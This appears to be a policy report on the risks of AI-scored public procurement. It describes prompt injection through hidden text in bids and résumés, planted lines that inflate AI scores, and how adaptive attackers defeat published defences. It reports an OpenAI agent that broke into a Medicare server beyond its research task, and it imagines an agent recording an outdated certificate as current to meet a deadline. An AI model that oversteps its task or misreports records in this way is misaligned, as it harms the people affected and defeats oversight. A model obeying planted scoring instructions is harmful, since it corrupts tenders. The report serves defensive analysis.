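Hidden text that contains no instruction seems to be more common than hidden instructions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real résumés and found hidden text meant to influence software in about 1% of them. More than 90% of these contained only hidden lists of skills or invented experience, which look like any other résumé text once software has extracted them. Detectors that analyse only the text therefore did badly. Two found 5% and 7% of the altered résumés in a test set. A third found 87%, but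 fewer than one in 100 of its alarms was correct.

The researchers got much better results by examining the page itself. Their cheaper method looks for tiny type, faint colours and text that leaves no visible ink, then asks a language model whether the passage looks like deliberate manipulation. It takes 1.35 seconds and costs about a hundredth of a cent per résumé, and 86% of its alarms were correct. The false alarms came mostly from decorative text and remnants of watermarks. A second method, which gives a model both the page images and the extracted text, was right 93% of the time. But it cost 134 times as much and sometimes timed out on documents of more than 20 pages, and many bids are longer than that.

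At the false-alarm rates of PhantomLint and the cheaper résumé method, the invented authority would wrongly flag between five and nine honest bids out of the 5,000 it receives each year, or perhaps more because bids are longer than résumés. An official could check these by hand, as long as the software only flags bids and does not exclude them automatically. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) reports a similar benefit in a simulation of attacks on government chatbots, where flagging doubtful messages instead of blocking them reduced the effective false-alarm rate from 13.8% to 2.9%.

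### Marking and screening what the model reads

The authority can also label the bid as outside text and screen it for suspicious content. Combining markers, fencing and screening stopped the most attacks in the municipal test.

However, the markers also made the model worse at reading honest applications. Alone or combined with the other defences, they reduced the share of applications in which the model got every required field right by 21.5 percentage points. Fencing alone reduced it by 2.5 points, and screening alone did not change it.

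Suppose an office receives 10,000 applications and 1% contain an attack, roughly the share of résumés with hidden text. Using all three defences instead of screening alone would stop about three more of the 100 attacks but cause errors in about 2,100 more honest applications. Screening alone would be the better choice, at least against the attacks in this study.

Results on longer tasks are also mixed. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs and found that strengthening the model's instructions was the best single defence, although its effect on ordinary work varied by model. Filters designed for chat were poor at recognising instructions planted in the material a model works with.

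### What happens when attackers adapt

A real attacker can revise an attack's wording after each failure. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against such attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second*. In the originally reported results, attackers' success rates were near zero against most of these defences. The researchers used software that proposed an attack, measured the result and tried to improve on it, and they also ran a contest with more than 500 people.

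| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Check the text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
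| PIGuard | Checks the text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the model's actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. In a selected group of tests, the software succeeded in 69% of scenarios, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

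These figures show what a persistent attacker with plenty of computing power can achieve. In the tests against detectors, the attacking software also received a confidence score after each attempt. A bidder gets no such feedback from a real tender, but can practise on a copy of the model or a similar one. The attack on MELON usually worked even without knowledge of the defence. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping some unsophisticated attacks.

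Later work has found much the same. *PIArena* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks did better than fixed ones against nearly every defence it tested, and that defences which worked on one set of tests often failed on another. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 500-round campaigns against models given a secret to protect. The strongest defences that relied on the model failed after about 250 rounds. By contrast, filtering the answers before the attacker saw them prevented any leak in 15,000 attacks.

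An authority could use an output filter to keep its system prompt out of the reasons it gives to bidders, because the filter can search for the prompt's text. A filter meant to catch false quality scores has no such text to search for, since a score of 73 is as plausible as 70.

### Models trained to rank instructions

Developers also train models to give the system prompt priority over anything in a document. This defence has improved quickly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models from 2025 and earlier. They succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably more resistant.

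OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in the company's own tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8.

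TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in the company's test environments, not the chance of a breach in practice. If each new wording had an independent 0.21% chance of working, a bidder would need about 480 attempts on average to succeed.

These gains require little of an authority, because the developer does the training, but the authority gets them only by moving to newer models. Pinning a version therefore also preserves its weaknesses. The authority has to weigh each new release's greater resistance against the work of replaying old cases.

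### Designs that limit a deceived model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always get round defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. If that is right, an authority should assume that some bids will deceive the model, and should restrict what the model can do. David C recommends that a model processing text from an outsider should have no more access than the outsider has. A bidder can't query the tax register or open a rival's file, so a model reading a bid shouldn't be able to either.

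Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six designs based on a similar principle. Once a system has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. One of the strictest designs is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It uses two models and an ordinary program:

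1. The first model sees only the official's request, never the bid. It writes a short program that sets out the steps, such as reading a certificate number and looking it up in a register.
2. The second model reads the bid and returns the values that the program needs. It can't call any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from, and blocks any step that the authority's rules forbid for a value from that source.

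An instruction hidden in the bid might make the second model return a wrong certificate number, but it can't add a step that emails the file to a competitor. The same approach protects payments, because a false account number planted in a document can't redirect money if the payment software takes account numbers only from an official register.

The restrictions can also prevent useful work. *AgentSys* (2026) tested CaMeL on a standard set of tasks for AI assistants. No attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 30% of the ordinary tasks and used more than twice as many tokens as two other protective designs. *AgentSys* presents a competing design, so its results for CaMeL may be closer to a worst case than to a typical result.

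*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examined why systems that track the source of data lose so much function, and found that the loss depended heavily on how designers connected the parts of a system and distributed the tools among them. Procurement should lose less function than general office work because every bid goes through the same steps, so the authority can write the program once instead of having a model plan each task. None of these studies measured the loss in a real tender.

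### False scores in a secure design

All of these designs protect actions, but an evaluation exists to judge the untrusted text itself. The model has to read Company A's description to score it, and the score has to affect the result. If a hidden sentence raises the score from 70 to 73, the wrong company can win even though every step follows the authorised program. Applied strictly, David C's rule would forbid a model that has read a bid from scoring it, because no bidder has the right to set its own score.

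Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their example of résumé screening. If a separate model call assesses each résumé, a dishonest applicant can't lower anyone else's score but can still raise their own. They note that an applicant could do the same by sending a particularly good-looking résumé. That is less reassuring in a tender, because a company that wins by offering a better boiler has to supply it, while one that wins through a hidden instruction doesn't have to supply anything better.

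Experiments confirm that a planted instruction can change a score. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) added one line to each essay telling the model to give full marks, which raised scores by at least 2 points and by an average of 6.43 on a 27-point scale. A 2-point rise would be equivalent to about 7 points on the boiler tender's 100-point quality scale, and Company A needs less than 3.

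*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested hidden instructions in research papers that had received low scores. When GPT-4o-mini reviewed them, scores rose for 96% of the papers from one conference but only 26% from another. An authority therefore can't assume that a result on one kind of document will hold for its own documents. GPT-4o-mini is an old model and the essay test used an unprotected prompt, so a newer, better-defended system may do much better.

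Attacks on scoring may carry over between models more easily than the jailbreak suffixes that researchers have tested. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes text tuned on a small open model to make an AI judge prefer a particular answer. This text worked in 88% of cases on Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% on GPT-4, and three detection methods missed 40% to 100% of attacks. These models are also old, but its success rates on them are several times higher than the 7.5% to 17% for jailbreak suffixes that carried over.

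### Giving the model less to judge

The authority can reduce the effect of a false score by splitting the evaluation into parts, most of which do not depend on the model's judgement. In the boiler tender, it could replace the single quality score with a published formula:

| Criterion | Quality points | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency | 40 | Certificate, checked against the certifier's register |
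| Length of guarantee | 25 | Web form, copied into the contract |
| Time to repair a breakdown | 25 | Web form, copied into the contract |
| Plan for working around lessons | 10 | Free text, scored by the model |

The model still reads the certificate, but it is allowed to return only a certificate number and an efficiency figure. If a planted sentence makes it report 98% when the certifier's register lists 92%, the software uses 92% and flags the difference. If the model returns another company's certificate number, the name in the register will not match. Hidden lists of impressive features, like those in the résumés, have no effect because the formula doesn't use them.

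The authority can't check a promised ten-year guarantee against any register, but it can write the promise into the contract, so that the company gets its points only by taking on the obligation. The guarantee and the repair time come from a form, so the model isn't needed for them, except perhaps to check that the attached documents agree. Cisneros-González and colleagues similarly recommend checking the figures in a model's summary against the official record, though they did not test how well this works.

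Under the original system, a successful hidden instruction could raise Company A's quality score from 70 to 100, adding 12 points to its total. Under the formula, the model controls only 10 quality points. If A deserves 6 of them, an instruction can add at most 4 more, which raises the total by 1.6 points. This is a much smaller gain, but A trailed by only one point, so it would still win.

The authority could halve the weight of the free text to 5 points. If A deserved 3 of those, it could gain at most 0.8 points in total, and it would lose. Or officials could score the free text themselves whenever it could change the winner. They would have to read a few pages from two or three bids, which is far less work than evaluating every bid in full.

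A fixed formula also has drawbacks. It gives no points for a good idea that nobody anticipated, such as temporary heaters that let a school stay open, and companies will design their offers around whatever earns points. A corrupt official can write criteria that fit one manufacturer, although publishing the formula gives rivals a chance to object. The result also depends more on the registers, so a false entry in one may help a bidder as much as a false score.

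### Deterring bidders who sign their names

If the authority finds hidden text in a bidder's documents, it knows which company to exclude, because the bidder signed them and wants to be paid. The Brazilian courts likewise knew whom to fine. Someone who plants instructions on a website, by contrast, may be impossible to trace.

Technical defences make such penalties more effective because they reduce the chance that cheating succeeds. In the earlier example with a 10% fine, the authority had to catch more than one attempt in seven to make cheating unprofitable. If defences reduced the success rate to 2.3%, as the combined defences did in the municipal test, the authority would have to catch only about one in 44.

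But the evidence for deterrence is weak. In one of the two sets of résumés Zhang and colleagues examined, the share with hidden text fell from about 1.2% in 2024 to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. They suspect applicants had become more cautious as employers learned about the technique. Some applicants may have switched to methods the detector missed, though, and all of them, like bidders, had an identity to protect.

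An authority can strengthen the deterrent by keeping every original file and searching it again as detectors improve. A company that escapes notice in March could then be excluded the following year, perhaps while the treasury is still paying for the boilers. For this to work, the tender rules should prohibit text a human reader can't see and make the bidder responsible for material it copies from subcontractors.

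Penalties have little effect on a criminal group that bids through a shell company with no assets, since the group can set up another company after a ban. The authority could require a deposit with each bid and keep it if the bid contains hidden instructions, but a large deposit would also discourage small, honest firms.

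## Stolen credentials and access to government registers

Somebody who steals the credentials of the authority's software can query government registers without going through the model, whereas a bidder who hides an instruction in a file depends on the model following it. The same credentials also determine how much harm the model can do if a document misleads it or if it goes beyond its task.

### The connections around the model

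The software that handles the boiler tender needs two kinds of credential. One is an API key, a long random string that it sends to the AI supplier with every request. The supplier's computers check the key against a list of active keys, run the model and charge the authority. Anyone with a copy of the key can send requests in the authority's name unless the supplier also restricts where requests may come from.

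The other is the login to a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The software uses it to run company and tax checks on each bidder, and to search the identity register for the person who signed the bid. An official may have to confirm a login on a phone. A program can't do that, so its account usually depends on a stored password or key, which works at any hour.

Some service accounts can only read records, while others can also change them. Someone with write access to the tax register could delete a debt that would exclude Company A from a tender, or invent one for Company B. The invented debt would keep B out of every tender until somebody corrected it, even if the model worked perfectly. An account that can release payments is more dangerous, because a thief can use it to steal money directly.

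### Why a service account is worth more than an official's login

A tax official can usually open tax records but not criminal records. A thief would need a login from each office to reach all the data the procurement software can access, and each extra theft would add to the risk of discovery. If Albania connected its planned 40 registers through one service account, the thief could reach the same data with a single stolen password.

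The records are also more useful to an attacker when combined. The tax register might show that Company B is short of work, which would help a rival guess how low B will bid. The company register shows who owns B, and the identity register shows where the owner lives. A criminal group could use the address to frighten the owner into dropping an appeal.

Misuse of a service account is also harder to notice. The hypothetical authority receives about 20 bids each working day. If its software checks every bidder in eight registers, it sends about 160 queries a day. A thief who adds five queries a day raises the total by about 3%, well within normal daily variation, and has 105 answers after 21 working days. An official who opened the same 105 files without a reason might have to explain it to a manager.

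### From a leaked key to a forged score

Suppose a contractor testing a fix to the procurement software pastes both credentials into a script and uploads it to a public code-sharing site on a Friday evening. That night, a thief's program that searches the site for strings that look like keys finds them. The contractor notices the mistake on Sunday and deletes the script, but both credentials still work because deleting the script does not deactivate them.

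With the API key, the thief can score draft bids using the authority's model, including a specially trained version that the public can't rent. The key doesn't let the thief change the score of a real bid, because the authority's software sends that bid in a separate request. With the service account, the thief can look up rivals. If the account can also record results, the thief can change Company A's quality score from 70 to 73 after the model has answered. The official who signs the award will see a plausible score, and Company A will win.

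This attack would leave traces in several logs. The supplier's log would show requests from an unfamiliar internet address that match no tender. The tax register's log would list the thief's queries under the name of the service account, so each would look legitimate. But a legitimate query belongs to a tender, and the authority's software should have logged it as well. If the registers received 165 queries on Tuesday and the software sent 160, someone else sent the other five. The forged score would also differ from the model's stored answer, which is still 70.

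These comparisons work only if someone makes them and the thief can't edit the logs. A thief who has taken over the authority's server can send queries from there, which then appear in both logs. An auditor would then have to check whether each query names a company that was bidding that day. In Albania, AKSHI manages both the public databases and procurement systems, so an insider there might be able to alter both sets of records. An organisation outside the agency should therefore receive a copy of each log entry as the software writes it.

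### The xAI key leak of July 2025

On 13 July 2025, Marko Elez, an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), posted a script called agent.py on GitHub that contained a private key for xAI's models. GitGuardian, a company that scans GitHub for exposed keys and alerts their owners, was the first to flag the leak. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a news site about computer crime, reported it on 14 July.

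Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys found that the key gave access to at least 52 models, the newest only days old. He emailed Elez, and the script soon disappeared from GitHub. The key still worked when KrebsOnSecurity published its report.

Elez had access to sensitive databases at the Social Security Administration, the Treasury, the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security. The xAI key did not give access to any of them, and the report describes no misuse of the key. Caturegli worried that someone who mishandles an API key may also mishandle more sensitive government information. The worry about one person's habits is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that government records leaked.

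In May 2025, KrebsOnSecurity had reported an earlier leak, in which another xAI key stayed on GitHub for two months. That key exposed models custom-made for working with internal data from Elon Musk's companies, including SpaceX and Tesla. The site's May report attributed this leak to an xAI employee, but its July report attributed it to a DOGE employee. The earlier leak is the closer parallel for an authority, because a model trained on past tenders would be just as private.

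### Agents that use the permissions they already have

An outsider needs a stolen key to query the registers, but an AI agent may already have permission. An agent is a model that chooses a step, carries it out with software tools and uses the result to choose the next one. To check a bidder's taxes, the model writes a short request with the register's name and a company number, and ordinary software sends it using the service account. The register checks only that the account has permission. The request looks the same whether it came from an official's instruction, a sentence hidden in a bid or a mistake in the model's plan.

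Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. They also advise assuming that an outsider may be able to recover a system prompt. An authority should never put a password in the prompt, because a model can repeat any text it receives.

An agent can also overreach without any attacker. Suppose an official tells an agent with broad permissions to complete the boiler file by Friday, but the tax register is out of service. The agent might find last year's certificate in another database and record it as current. Every log entry would show a valid account acting within its permissions.

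### The Medicare breach of June 2026

In an incident in Australia, an AI agent went far beyond its task. The agent belonged to OpenAI, not the Australian government, and OpenAI was running it internally without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament.

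The agent's task was to research medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026 it tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a flaw that let it run commands on the server through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file, which showed that it could write to the server as well as read from it. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted any data, or kept a way back in.

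OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of test and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address for tips from the public, and the agency's security team took almost 36 hours to start dealing with it. The team confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email, so the government was responsible for a small part of the delay.

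Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public during a visit to the United Nations in late September. He criticised OpenAI's timing (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*) and raised "extreme concern" with its chief executive, Sam Altman (Open Magazine, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data*). The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, investigated. Three other government systems were potentially compromised, according to the headline of Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the incident has strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

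The agent exploited a server flaw without a stolen key or government permission, so tighter service accounts would not have stopped it. But an agent that behaved this way inside a procurement system might not need a flaw, because it would already have working credentials. The delay also shows the risk of relying on a supplier to report what its agents do. An authority can require its own supplier to report incidents to a named officer within a day, but this would not bind companies it has no contract with.

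### The Binance theft

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 did involve stolen credentials and an organisation's own AI tool. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's incident report:

1. In June an engineer on the team responsible for the exchange's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the wallets.
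2. In September a second engineer, who was looking for a job, went through interviews with an invented company and downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
3. On 20 October the attackers used the compromised computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
4. On 29 October they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that authorises transfers from the wallets. They took 233 million units of one cryptocurrency in four minutes, then moved on to others.

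Binance said about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

Commentators disagree about how far AI was responsible. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames employees who let AI write their programs. The details only weakly support this. The first engineer wanted to install an AI coding tool, clicked a malicious advertisement and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing software. Someone looking for a tool unrelated to AI could have made the same mistake.

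Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the internal AI tool the only new element in the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he calls the other steps familiar, including reused credentials and an over-broad permission to deploy software, and says that "none of it required a model". His account fits the sequence of events better than Landymore's headline, but it doesn't establish that the attackers needed the AI tool to reach the two developers.

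If an authority gives its staff an assistant that can reach many colleagues' files or computers, an attacker who takes over one junior official's laptop could use the assistant's permissions as well as the official's own. To prevent this, the assistant should act with the permissions of whoever is using it, not with a powerful account that everyone shares.

### Limiting what each credential can do

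The main remedy is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend it for agents, together with narrowly defined tools, human approval and logs of every transaction. In the boiler tender, the authority could replace its single service account with several that each have narrower access.

| Task | What the account can do | What a thief could do with it |
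|---|---|---|
| Check taxes | Send a company number and receive yes or no | Learn whether a company owes tax |
| Score the technical description | Send text to the model | Rehearse bids and run up the bill |
| Record the score | Add one score per bid in an open tender | Enter a false score before the real one arrives |
| Prepare a payment | Propose payment of an approved invoice | Propose a payment early |

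None of these accounts can change a register. A thief could still use them to read records, so the tax register should return only a yes or no instead of the company's whole file. The account that records scores needs to add new scores but can't replace existing ones. If a thief enters a false score first, the real one will fail to save and somebody will investigate.

The separation gives no protection if one stolen file contains all four keys, or if one administrator can use all of them. Somebody also has to set up each account, renew its key and close it when the task ends, so an overworked IT department will be tempted to go back to one account that can do everything.

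Short-lived keys reduce the damage from a leak. The software can request a new key every hour from a separate key server, and each key expires after an hour. In the earlier example, the key uploaded on Friday evening would have expired long before the contractor noticed on Sunday. Short-lived keys give little protection against someone who controls the server that requests them, because that person can request new ones too. The key server also has to be very reliable, since every tender stops when it fails.

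Spending caps limit what a thief can do before anyone reacts. Suppose scoring a bid costs 10 US cents, the authority normally spends $2 a day, and the supplier stops processing requests at $4. A thief with the API key can then run about 20 trials a day, or 420 in 21 working days. That is still plenty for a patient bidder, but the doubled bill would be easy to notice. A low cap also lets a thief stop the authority's work by using up the day's allowance before noon. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list "denial-of-wallet" attacks, which run up the victim's costs, among the threats to availability. Separate allowances for each task would at least keep the rest of the system running.

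Payments need a stronger check because the authority may not get the money back. At Binance, valid credentials were apparently enough to make the service authorise transfers. A treasury should treat a message from the procurement system as a request and check it against its own records. Suppose the ministry has already paid €1.5 million of the €2 million boiler contract, and a stolen account proposes another €700,000. The treasury's software checks the signed contract, finds that only €500,000 remains, and refuses the payment. Before any payment, it also takes the bank account number from an official register and confirms with the schools that the boilers have arrived.

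The treasury's check is useful only if it is independent of the procurement agent. If the agent can edit the contract database that the treasury consults, a thief with the agent's credentials can raise a contract's value and then request the payment. The treasury should therefore keep its own copy of each contract from the day of signing, and accept changes only with a signature from an official who has no access to the agent's accounts. It could also hold the first payment to any new bank account for two days and notify the company at its old contact details.

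These checks protect the money only after the award. If a forged score won Company A the contract, the treasury would find a genuine signature, real boilers and the right bank account, and would pay.

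## Loss of access when a supplier or its government withdraws the model

An authority that rents its model can lose access to it even if its own security is sound. A data centre may fail, or the supplier may retire the model. The authority and the supplier may have a contract dispute, or the supplier's government may order the company to stop serving certain customers. In each case the API stops working and bids wait unscored, but the amount of warning the authority gets varies greatly.

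| Cause | Warning | How long the loss lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical outage | None | Usually minutes or hours | Microsoft's Azure cloud, October 2025: more than eight hours |
| Retirement of the model | Usually two months or more | Permanent | OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on the API, 2025: three months' warning |
| Contract dispute | Three days in this example | Until the two sides settle, if they do | The Pentagon and Anthropic, from February 2026 |
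| Government order | A few hours at most in this example | Until the government lifts it | Claude Fable 5, June 2026: 19 days |

The figures for disputes and government orders come from one case each, so the next case could be much shorter or longer.

### Outages and retirements

Outages happen often enough that an authority should expect them. ChatGPT and OpenAI's API worked badly or not at all for many users during much of 10 June 2025. On 29 October 2025, a faulty configuration change disrupted Azure, the cloud on which Diella reportedly runs. If the invented authority lost its model for a working day, it would postpone four awards worth €8 million and could probably catch up within the week. A lost day would do more harm to a family waiting for emergency aid than to a company waiting for a boiler contract.

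Suppliers retire old models to free computers for newer ones. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API in July, less than five months after releasing it. That August, OpenAI replaced the older models in the ChatGPT app with GPT-5 overnight, without giving users such notice. It restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, after many complained. An authority whose officials work in an app may therefore get less notice than one whose software uses the API.

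Sixty days is enough to replay old cases on a new model if the authority already has a set of test cases. Reviewing past decisions is harder, because an appeal or a corruption trial can take years, and by then perhaps nobody outside the supplier could rerun the boiler tender on the model that scored it. The stored request and answer would show that Company B got 80 for quality, but not whether 80 was its usual score or a lucky result from a single run. The authority could avoid this by scoring its old bids several more times before the model is withdrawn and keeping the results. At 10 US cents a run, scoring a year's 5,000 bids another 20 times would cost $10,000.

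### The June 2026 suspension

In early June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards removed, for a smaller group of customers. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute said on 9 June that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a jailbreak, or way round Fable 5's safeguards, that would work on almost any request. The same article cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive had warned US officials about a jailbreak his researchers had found. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the White House had asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and that the company had declined.

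Customers seem to have known nothing about this argument. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive, a legal order that restricts, on national security grounds, who may use a product. The directive required it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that day.

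Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes the reasons for the order. The company said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of program files and fix the flaws in them, which other public models such as GPT-5.5 could also do. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The company had an interest in playing down the jailbreak, and the government did not publish its evidence.

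Access came back in stages. On 27 June Anthropic announced that the government had allowed a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide on 1 July. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that Anthropic had in the meantime agreed to add filters against harmful cybersecurity requests, let the government test new models before release, and share information about jailbreaks and misuse.

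If the invented authority had relied on Fable 5, it would have lost access for 12 working days, in which it normally makes 48 awards worth €96 million. The service would also have been slightly different when it returned, because the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered some routine programming requests while Anthropic adjusted Fable 5's new cybersecurity filters. Evaluating boilers was unlikely to trigger those filters, but the authority would still have had to rerun old cases before it resumed scoring.

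Few public bodies can have been in this position, because the models were only days old and all other Claude models stayed available. An authority that had pinned Opus 4.8 would have seen no change. Software that always requests the newest model was more exposed, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Version pinning would therefore have helped here too, though partly by luck, since a later order could just as well cover an older model.

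Greenberg Traurig also advised customers to look for indirect connections to the model. An authority may buy procurement software from a local firm without knowing that the software sends bids to Fable 5. Redirecting those requests to another model might take an engineer an hour, but the law firm recommended first checking whether data rules, promises to customers or validation procedures allow it. A ministry that has told bidders how it will evaluate them may not be allowed to switch models during the tender.

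### How other countries reacted

The order treated allies and adversaries alike. Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, said the EU was assessing the practical consequences and that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The British member of parliament Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. He saw the order as a sign that sovereignty was now "more about code than cannons". The French politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau described the order as a wake-up call and urged Europeans to support companies such as Mistral AI, in Paris. SiliconANGLE reported these reactions within two days of the order, before anyone knew how long the suspension would last.

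Foreign authorities were in a worse position than American ones throughout. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, only foreigners would have lost the models. The government also first relaxed the order for US organisations. Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known use of American export controls against a particular leading AI model, so foreign governments had little reason to plan for it before June. If Albania's tender system runs on an OpenAI model, as Diella reportedly does, a similar order to OpenAI could stop it from evaluating bids, even if the order was not aimed at Albania.

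### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's other conflict with the US government began with a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), one of two rulings on the case.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. The contract terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software could select and attack a target without a human decision. At first the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

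In talks that autumn about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's shared platform, the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to attack targets by itself, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. The Pentagon replied that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations.

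On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary), gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

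The formal designation is dated 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. Negotiations were still under way that day, when the under secretary Emil Michael wrote to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems.

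Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth's announcement about contractors had no legal basis. According to the legal update *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the court that contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and could even use it to write software for a national security system unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. By then, many contractors had begun to review or end their reliance on Claude. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Trade associations described cancelled contracts and said companies had to re-engineer the products they sold to the government.

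The department's behaviour was inconsistent. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model a month after the order to remove the company's products. On 23 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the agency had lost access to the newer version, Mythos 5. The headline links this loss to the designation, but the export controls were also in force that week.

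### How long the removal took

The dispute offers a rare chance to measure how long it takes a government to remove a model.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the president's order | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | The General Services Administration suspends Claude on its platform for federal agencies, and the government's personnel office blocks access |
| 3 March | 4 | The Department of Veterans Affairs suspends access |
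| About 6 March | 7 | The Treasury no longer has Anthropic's models |
| 8 June | 101 | The Pentagon is still testing replacements for its classified systems |
| 10 September | 195 | The Pentagon has moved about 90% of its classified work |
| 5 October | 220 | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude |

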